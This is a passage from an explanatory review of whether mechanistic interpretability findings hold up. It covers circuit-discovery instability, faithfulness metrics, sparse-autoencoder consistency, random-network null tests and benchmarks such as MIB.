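Outsiders have repeated some of this on open models. Anthropic published a commentary on the paper by Neel Nanda, which, according to Anthropic's introduction, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda works for a competitor, Google DeepMind, so his agreement is stronger evidence than a colleague's would be. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a blog post explaining the paper, also reproduces a small example on an open model. As with circuit tracing, these repetitions provide evidence about the method and about whether similar patterns exist in other networks. Repeating the experiments on Claude requires access that only Anthropic can give.

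### Proposals for checking more of the work

If checking is slow and unrewarding, one remedy is to organise it better. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, argue that hospitals, carmakers and financial regulators will not rely on mechanistic findings until somebody can certify them as valid. In their main example, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study eventually found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

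Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post reruns, criticisms, negative results and small extensions of published work at any time. They note that much of this material already exists, but in private correspondence, chat servers and social-media threads that few people see and that may disappear. Practices that prove useful there would become written guidelines, which professional auditors could apply. Auditors would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on.

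Lan and colleagues cite as one precedent MIAME, a standard in biology that lists the minimum information a report on a microarray experiment must include for others to interpret and reproduce it. A similar rule for research on internals would have required the acronym project to disclose that it had used only 20 examples. It would have helped less with the two contradictory studies, which could both have reported everything and still disagreed. Certification would therefore have to cover the choice of method as well as the reporting, and Lan and colleagues accept that the field has not yet agreed on good practice. Their system is still a proposal, and they warn that a checklist can give a false sense of rigour and that nobody should trust an auditing system until it has been tested and refined.

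Another remedy is to automate the work. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that propose hypotheses about how models work, run the experiments and check the results, using a library of 32 established methods. For one test, the researchers picked 16 recent papers on subjects from emotion to multilingual models. The system received only the claim to test, not the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiment. In the terms used here, this tests replicability, because the design is new.

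Three human experts graded each attempt on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on each, roughly 9 to 13 points above Claude Code and 31 to 38 points above AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins. Its scores varied by subject, and the experts gave it only 67.4% on safety papers.

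These percentages measure how soundly the system worked, not the share of the 16 claims that held up. An attempt that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly, so readers can't judge the reliability of the 16 papers from these scores. Wang and colleagues also left the papers' titles for a later data release, which makes the test harder to inspect.

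The weaker systems ran into difficulties similar to those human researchers face. AI Scientist often used up its allowed attempts dealing with missing software and unusual file layouts and locating model weights, and finished with little more than a minimal program. Claude Code handled these problems better but sometimes replaced the method a claim required with a different one. It also used a fixed strength when altering activations, whereas Mechanist tuned the strength on separate data. A reader who saw only that an automated rerun had "failed" could not tell whether the original claim was false or the system had tested something else.

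Automated checking also brings back the problem of closed models. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, and Wang and colleagues used Claude models for the agents in their case studies. Anthropic can change or withdraw these models, so a study of GPT-2 may stay repeatable longer than the automated check on it.

Shared tools for open models are a more modest remedy, but they are already available. By 2026 Neuronpedia listed an early version of a program for replicating interpretability papers, a program that applies standard methods for studying internals to open models with one line of code, and a page for comparing features side by side. With tools like these, a second researcher doesn't have to rebuild the software before testing a claim, but the original researchers still have to publish their data and say which examples they used.

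## Does repeating the analysis give the same result?

A finding may vanish when someone uses other prompts or a slightly different setting, even if the code gives the same figures every time it runs. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, call this estimation error and distinguish it from three problems that people often confuse with it. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly, for instance because no small circuit reproduces the behaviour. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The third is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when a probe detects grammatical number and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

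Estimation error is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers only need to repeat the analysis with something changed. They have done this for circuits, circuit scores, and SAEs.

### How a program picks out a circuit

Yao and colleagues chose some of the neurons in their verb-agreement circuit by hand. Automatic methods instead score every connection in the network and keep the highest-scoring ones. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections if each attention head and each layer's set of neurons is counted as one unit, as is usual.

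Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, break the procedure into steps. The first is activation patching, applied to one connection at a time. With a prompt x and an altered partner x′, such as a plural and a singular sentence opening, the score of a connection e is

S(e) = Y(x, with e set to its value on x′) − Y(x)

where Y measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The program averages each connection's score over all the prompts, ranks the connections, and keeps those above a cut-off.

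The exact calculation takes two runs of the model for each connection and each prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts. Most researchers therefore use a shortcut called edge attribution patching (EAP). It measures how fast Y changes when the connection's value changes very slightly, then multiplies that rate by the full difference between the two values. The estimate can be wrong if the rate varies between those values. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the rate at several points between them.

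The cut-off makes the result fragile. If the circuit is limited to 100 connections, the one ranked 101st is left out even if its score is almost equal to that of the one ranked 100th. Changing a few prompts, the way the scores are averaged, or the kind of ablation can reverse their order.

Researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60. Together they contain 100 + 100 − 60 = 140 different connections, so the index is 60/140, or 0.43, even though each circuit contains 60% of the other's connections. To reach 0.8, they would have to share 89.

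### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of which had extra training to follow instructions. They used three standard tasks: verb agreement, the "greater-than" task with years that Goodfire also used, and indirect-object identification. In the last task, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary".

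For most combinations of model and task, they drew 100 bootstrap samples and searched for a circuit using each one. To make each sample, they drew prompts at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. This imitates collecting the data again. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of circuits. The figure in brackets is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

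| Model | Greater-than | Indirect object | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | – | 0.67 (11%) | 1.00 (8%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 (21%) | 0.39 (66%) | 0.66 (80%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 (21%) | 0.34 (69%) | 0.69 (75%) |

The average over the eight combinations is 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Only one combination, verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, reaches it, and there all 100 samples gave exactly the same circuit.

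The errors matter as much as the overlaps. Llama's verb-agreement circuits are fairly similar to one another but consistently poor, disagreeing with the model on at least three quarters of the prompts. In the four Llama combinations with errors above 60%, the method hardly found a working circuit, so its instability there is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be. The greater-than results are more worrying, because those circuits match the model on about four prompts in five and still overlap by less than half.

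The overlap also depends on how the analysis is repeated. With newly generated datasets of the same type, the average overlap rose to 0.79, and with paraphrased prompts it was 0.80, though the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than the individual connections are under sampling noise. But it is odd that new data changed the circuits less than reshuffled old data did. The error of the indirect-object circuits in Llama-3.2-1B also fell, from 66% to 15%. A drop that large suggests the two tests differed in more than the choice of prompts, so 0.56 is not a general rate for circuit discovery.

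#### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation comes from the network itself, because a connection that matters a lot in one sentence may matter much less in another. When Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly for GPT-2 Small, a typical connection's score had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the EAP shortcut, which added noise, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

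The average score can still be reliable when individual scores vary. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. That is accurate enough to separate a very important connection from an unimportant one, but not to rank two connections whose scores differ by 3%. We would therefore expect circuits to share a core of important connections and differ in the borderline ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure might not reveal such a core, because it counts every connection equally.

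The analyst's choices can affect the result even more than the prompts do. On the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the method on the instruction-trained Llama. One version, which took the median of the scores and replaced activations with those from the altered prompt, gave a circuit of 10 connections. Another, which summed the scores and replaced activations with their mean, gave a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared 3 connections, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

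*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) offers a partial remedy for sampling noise. Its experiments divide the prompts by sentence template, because different templates activate different circuits. A circuit averaged over several templates would therefore depend on how many prompts in the sample used each template. The paper also introduces a method called CEAP and reports that its circuits vary less than EAP-IG's across samples of 1,000 prompts and are about as faithful.

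Better sampling does not remove the effect of the analyst's choices. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits for one task in GPT-2 Small varied with defensible choices, such as the type of ablation and the size threshold. The circuits were still more alike than random circuits of the same size, with an instability of 0.27 against 0.42, so the method did better than chance.

### Scores that depend on the ablation

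Researchers who agree on a circuit may still disagree about how good it is. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) looked at seven earlier studies and found that no two had tested their findings in quite the same way. The researchers in those studies had to decide, among other things, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace the activations with, and whether to do so at every word.

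Miller and colleagues' main case was a well-known circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and others had worked out by hand. Faithfulness here is the gap between the circuit's scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap. Wang's team ablated every component outside the circuit and got 87%. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median was well above 100%, so the circuit's gap was larger than the whole model's. This concerned them because Wang's team had described the circuit as a set of connections, which made ablating connections the fairer test. Replacing activations with those from another prompt, rather than with an average, generally lowered faithfulness, as did ablating at every word.

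Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Suppose the model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 75% and 200%, or 138% overall. On the real data, too, averaging the percentages gave a much higher score. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit could have a respectable average and still match the model badly on many individual sentences.

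Some of these discrepancies arise because the analyses test different things. Setting an activation to zero removes all the information it carries, including information common to all the prompts, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. A circuit that passes this test must include the parts that determine that a name is needed. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts keeps the common information, so the circuit needs only the parts that determine which name is correct.

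Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on a tiny network compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection breaks the program, but swapping in its value from another input changes nothing. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and then penalized search methods for missing it, although those methods tested connections by swapping. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to search for the circuit and to define the correct one, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

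A faithfulness of 87% therefore means little without a description of the test. The same is true of the 78% and 83% that Yao and colleagues reported for their verb-agreement circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders trained twice

SAEs add another source of variation, because their training starts from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

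Paulo and Belrose then matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other. Every feature has two vectors, one that determines when it is active and one that it contributes to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if both vectors had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) They found that 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M with SAEs of about 32,000 features, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features.

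Well-matched features tended to mean the same thing. One that responded to adverbs of frequency, such as "often", had a nearly identical partner. But the closest available match for a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations was a feature for fragments of longer words. The unmatched features were often interpretable, so any single SAE probably misses some that another run would find. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in no other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

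#### The case for consistent features

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such pessimism is premature and that the field should make feature consistency a priority. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia-160M and reached a consistency of 0.80. This figure is the average cosine similarity between matched features, not the percentage of features shared, so it is not comparable with the 30%. Their other results suggest a real improvement, since about 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. However, they tried many settings and kept those that gave the most consistent features. Their SAEs were also smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, who had found that smaller SAEs overlap more.

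Consistency depended heavily on how often a feature was active. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most common. The overall average would therefore be less reassuring to a researcher looking for something unusual, such as signs of a rare and dangerous behaviour.

Song and colleagues credit much of their success to the TopK design, which allows only a fixed number of features to be active at once. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than the older ReLU design, which discourages activity with a penalty. The largest later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), compared several designs on GPT-2 and found the same. With TopK, about 10% of the features reappeared in almost no other run, compared with fewer than 1% with ReLU, but the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately.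 Song and colleagues tuned each design for consistency, which may explain why they ranked the two differently.

#### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but roughly half the features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. Longer training helped at first, but about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

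The unstable features mattered little individually. They were active less often than the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words. Removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity.

The vectors of the unstable features changed from run to run but lay in much the same region of the activation space each time, so they were not pure noise. The vectors from different runs may have been different sets of axes for the same region, much as two surveyors can map the same field using different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the plane, but with different directions within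 it each time. This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in a real model.

### When does the variation matter?

How serious this variation is depends on the claim. If a researcher says that GPT-2 compares years using 28 particular connections, a second analysis that finds 10 connections, only 3 of which are among the 28, is a serious problem. If the claim is only that a small part of the network can reproduce the behaviour, both analyses may support it. The two Llama circuits with 3 shared connections had errors of 19% and 20%, so they matched the full model about equally well. They could still fail on different prompts or work in different ways. More careful sampling cannot settle the question of identifiability, which is whether evidence can ever single out one of them.

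There is also evidence that circuits from different analyses sometimes differ in what they do, not only in which connections they contain. *Explanation Multiplicity* compared both for one task in one model. Agreement in what the circuits did was close to chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.01 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so defensible analyses had produced circuits that functioned differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found interchangeable circuits for "is" and "are", but we can't assume that different circuits are always versions of one mechanism.

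The same distinction applies to SAEs. Song and colleagues gave one SAE twice as many features as their artificial data contained. Each run recovered the true features well, with a similarity of 0.95, but the runs were less similar to one another, at 0.77, because the spare features allowed several good solutions. Researchers can tolerate this variation if they use an SAE to form hypotheses and then test them by other means, but not if they hope to list every feature in a model and check from the list that the model will never lie.

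### Reporting the variation

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to publish the average overlap between circuits from at least 100 bootstrap samples and the spread of the circuit error. They would also like researchers to report what happens when the strength of the intervention changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends confidence intervals or their equivalent for every explanation, and notes that resampling need not take much computation because researchers can reuse stored activations. For faithfulness scores, Miller and colleagues mainly ask for an exact description of the test.

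A researcher can report how often each connection appears across repeated analyses, since a circuit has no single number to put an interval around. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small by varying the data and the method together, and the connection frequencies across those circuits are more informative than any one of the 330 diagrams. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. The most frequent, from the second-to-last bank of neurons to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, while about half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10%.

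*CIRCUS* (2026) applies this idea by running circuit discovery under many settings and sorting the connections into a core, a group that depends on the settings, and noise. *Certified Circuits* (2026) includes a component only if it turns up often enough under random deletions from the dataset, which guarantees that limited changes to the data will not alter the circuit. In tests on 100 classes of photographs, the certified circuits also stayed much the same across 40 random seeds. However, the method does not decide whether borderline components belong in the circuit, and some of them may be important to how the network works.

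So far, the tests of *CIRCUS* cover only models with one or two billion parameters and short factual prompts. Its frequencies also depend on which settings the analyst includes, so an analyst who tried only a few similar settings could report a core that looks very stable.

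## Can the methods tell real structure from none?

A method that reported structure in every network would look stable when researchers repeated the analysis. To find out whether it detects real structure, they have to test it on systems where they already know the answer. Some of these systems lack the structure the method is meant to detect, so any it finds there is a false positive. In others, researchers built the mechanism themselves and can check whether the method finds it.

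### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. When they analysed the scan with a method common at the time, several spots in the fish's brain appeared to respond to the pictures. The method ran a separate statistical test on each of the many small cubes that make up a brain scan, but did not correct for the number of tests.

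*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each sentence's activations at every layer. They then found the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and tested each for correlation with whether the reviewer liked the film. Some correlations had p < 0.05, meaning chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time.

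If researchers run enough tests, some will pass by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 13 layers (BERT's 12 and the input embeddings) had 50 components, with one test for each. At a threshold of 0.05, about 32 of the 650 tests would pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.00008 and keeps the probability of even one false alarm to at most 5%. The researchers left out the correction on purpose, and they don't expect their correlations to remain significant after it.

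A simple probe trained on the random BERT's activations also predicted whether a review was positive, and it did better than chance on sentences outside its training data. A random network still gives each word its own fixed vector, so "awful" has a similar effect on the activations wherever it appears, and the probe can learn to associate that effect with bad reviews. The activations therefore do contain information about sentiment, but the probe's success doesn't show that BERT learned it.

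Researchers knew about this danger before 2025. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tried saliency maps on networks with random weights. Some types of map barely changed but others did, so the check could separate better methods from worse ones. A year later, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes, in which they gave every word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising words. Hewitt and Liang recommended reporting how much better a probe does on the real task than on the arbitrary one.

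### A test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such checks into a general test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B null models, such as copies with random weights, and then calculate

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

If training had made no difference, the trained network's score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 networks, so it would come top with probability 1/(B + 1). With B = 20 that is 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 random networks can be enough to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. But the trained network has to beat all 20, because if even one random network does as well, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

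Testing many layers raises the chance of a false positive, as testing many voxels did in the dead salmon study. A Bonferroni correction for 13 layers lowers the significance threshold to 0.0038, which no result can reach with fewer than 259 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network would require fewer networks, because it is a single test.

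The researchers tried the method on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, this time with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random BERTs, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label.

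The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than the random layers by roughly 25 standard deviations, so training had added some knowledge of geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

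BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because a test can miss a real difference. When activations are averaged over a whole sentence, knowing which words occurred may be enough to do well. BERT's other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available from the words themselves, and the comparison shows that this part should not be attributed to training.

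The result also depends on the choice of null model. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the network. Several of these controls need no more than one extra run of the model, so the extra computation is a weak reason for leaving them out. Passing them is still weak evidence, because a probe can do better on the trained network than on every random one by detecting something that the trained network learned but never uses. Interventions can also produce false positives, since some causal methods can fit an explanation to a random network.

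### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

An SAE produces tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to read, so researchers often judge it by automatic scores. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether those scores depend on the network having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In another, they replaced all the weights except the trained embeddings. The third was the model before training. As a control, they also kept the trained weights but gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared.

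To score a feature, a language model first describes it from passages that activate it. The model then uses the description to predict whether marked words in a set of passages activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The control, which had trained weights but no consistent vector for each word, scored close to 0.5. This suggests that the score depends mostly on those consistent vectors.

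Heap and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Suppose a word's vector x is a combination of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks sometimes made the data look sparser. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in real language models.

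The paper's first version was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The newer title puts the fault in the scores, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that SAEs may still capture things that only trained models contain, and they found a measure that picks up a difference. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

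where pₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token t. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it stayed lower, because their features mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens.

The scores of trained and random networks don't always overlap, either. The gap was wider in the smaller Pythia models, and an earlier study of one-layer language models found that the automatic scores separated the two well. Another study found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess data is very unlike language. A particular concept tends to be rare in text, which helps an SAE find it, but a useful chess concept such as a knight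 fork need not be rare.

Solinsky and Pakhomov observed that removing a feature from a trained model changed a verb from plural to singular. This test cannot be run on a random network, which cannot predict text, so their result is supported by more than a plausible description of the feature.

#### Random parts in the autoencoder

Even intervention tests may be easier to pass than they look. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, they froze the decoder at random values and trained only the encoder. The decoder holds the vectors that features contribute to the reconstruction, and the encoder determines when features are active. In another version, they froze the encoder's weights. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's vectors could move, but each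 had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, and compared them with ordinary ones. The soft-frozen version nearly matched the ordinary SAE's score for descriptions, 0.88 against 0.90. On recognising a concept, such as a programming language, from a single feature, the version with a random decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Spots in the salmon's brain appeared active for the same reason.

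Their intervention test used facts about cities. It transferred feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and succeeded if the model then placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as the language spoken there. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 once enough features were active, and the soft-frozen ones reached 0.78. SAEs with a fully random decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62. The test trained a mask to select which features to transfer, so some of the success may come from the mask rather than the SAE.

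The soft-frozen SAEs can still learn a lot. A vector can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and also 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse at the intervention test and at reconstruction, where they explained about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. Training the whole SAE therefore does help, though several popular scores barely change. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how SAEs are evaluated, not a verdict on SAEs.

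### Systems whose workings are known

Random controls can show that a method finds structure where there is none, but not whether it would find a mechanism that exists. In 2017, the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested their field's methods on the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip running three video games and treated it as a brain, recording from its transistors and disabling them one at a time.

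Some transistors were necessary for one game, such as *Donkey Kong*, but not the other two. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that the game happens to need. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in an animal's cells might have concluded that the cells were specialised for one behaviour. Other standard analyses also gave tidy results that revealed little about how the chip processes information. The measurements were sound, and anyone with the simulation could repeat them.

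Ablating part of a neural network is much the same experiment. If a researcher disables some neurons and the model then gets verbs wrong, this shows that those neurons matter for verbs in the sentences tested. It doesn't establish whether the neurons exist to handle verbs, but testing the model on other tasks would help to answer that.

Researchers can test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they have chosen. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct level of activity, though nobody knows either for a real model. When all the features were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, a related design that fixes the average number of active features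 instead of the number for each input, recovered 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations.

In a second dataset, some features were much more common than others, as in real language. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the three other designs between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common features. Yet every design explained about 71% of the variation, so a researcher could not have told them apart from that figure alone.

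The artificial features were also active independently of one another, whereas in real text a feature for France will often appear alongside one for Paris. Korznikov and colleagues think such correlations would make the features even harder to recover.

#### Networks with a built-in circuit

Researchers can also build a whole network to a known design. Tracr, a tool from 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The tiny network on which Miller and colleagues' three circuit searches eventually succeeded was built this way. Their success is encouraging, but weights produced like this are unusually orderly, and a method that works on them could still fail on the messier weights that training normally produces.

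InterpBench (2024) was designed to get closer to natural networks. Each of its networks was trained to carry out a task through a circuit specified in advance. The training procedure swapped internal values between inputs and penalised the network whenever its output did not change as the circuit predicted. Parts outside the circuit were not supposed to affect the output. The weights therefore come from training, but ordinary language models are not trained this way.

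### A public scoreboard

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) borrowed this idea for *MIB*, a public benchmark of internal methods. One part ranks methods for finding circuits, using four ordinary language models and four tasks, including indirect-object identification, simple arithmetic and school science questions. Researchers submit their circuits to an online leaderboard, which scores them on private test data, some of which uses names that do not appear in the public examples. Random circuits provide a baseline.

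The main score uses faithfulness, defined as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the right answer beats the wrong one, C is the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. The benchmark calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and measures the average distance between f and 1. A distance of 0 means that the circuits matched the full model at every size. Using a range of sizes avoids the arbitrary cut-off that made single circuits so fragile.

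This score doesn't measure whether the connections are the right ones, because nobody knows which ones are right in an ordinary model. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a fifth model to identify indirect objects through a known circuit. For this model, they report the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one outside it. The table compares the two scores for several methods.

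| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The results in the two columns often conflict. Exact patching produced the most faithful circuits for GPT-2 but ranked the true connections of the known circuit below the others more often than not. Information flow routes, which makes no interventions and only looks for parts whose outputs resemble the inputs of later parts, did poorly on GPT-2 but recovered much of the known circuit. A circuit that closely matches a model's behaviour may therefore consist of the wrong connections.

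No single number here deserves much weight. The columns come from different networks, and the known-circuit column comes from just one artificial network. Random circuits should average 0.50 in that column but scored 0.44, which suggests a lot of noise. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that testing connections one by one may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

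#### Finding a variable

Another part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular intermediate result. In 17 + 25, for example, adding 7 and 5 carries a one. If a researcher has located the carried digit inside a model, replacing it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama 3.1, a method that learns directions for this purpose produced the expected answer 54% of the time, averaged over layers, compared with 47% for choosing suitable neurons and 38% for choosing SAE features. On the benchmark as a whole, SAE features were no better than neurons.

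Llama may not add numbers by carrying a one, so this is not quite a known-answer test. A low score could mean either that the method is poor or that the model adds numbers in some other way.

#### The 2025 contest

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark, open to other researchers. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, making practical use of the variation that Méloux and colleagues had measured. Another averaged several methods. Both improved on some earlier scores, but there was no overall winner. The third team's method had a distance of only 0.02 from GPT-2 on indirect objects, but its distance from Qwen-2.5 on the same task was 0.57, not much better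 than a random circuit's.

None of the eight methods has a score on the known circuit. The contest therefore shows progress in matching models' behaviour, but it does not show whether the newer methods are better at finding the connections that produce it.

A fourth team entered two methods for locating variables, and its gains were larger. In Llama 3.1, its simpler method located the variable for a city's continent with 84% success, against 75% for the best earlier method. Both methods transform the activations more flexibly than earlier ones did. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method may find a variable that isn't in the model, just as a complex probe can learn a property on its own. A random network would be an obvious control, and they ask for more checks of this kind.

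### The objection that nothing kills bad ideas

Critics also make the more general argument that internal research has no public benchmark for whether a network "now makes sense". People who build more capable models can get away with careless statistics because a method that fails to raise a benchmark score is usually soon dropped, even though the benchmarks have faults. In internal research, an attractive diagram can prompt years of further work before anyone shows that it was mostly noise, as happened with some saliency maps.

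The history of SAEs partly supports this complaint. Researchers had been training them on large language models for some time before they learned how well random networks scored. The check required no new technology, and Adebayo and colleagues had published a version of it for image classifiers years earlier. Researchers would probably have run it sooner if the field had been stricter about using controls.

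One way to check whether a method finds real structure is to try it on a practical task. When Smith and colleagues used SAEs to detect harmful requests, a linear probe did better, and the team changed what it worked on as a result. But this measures usefulness, and a correct account of a circuit might be useless for detecting harmful requests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a false finding can score well even on a test of usefulness if the test has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty.

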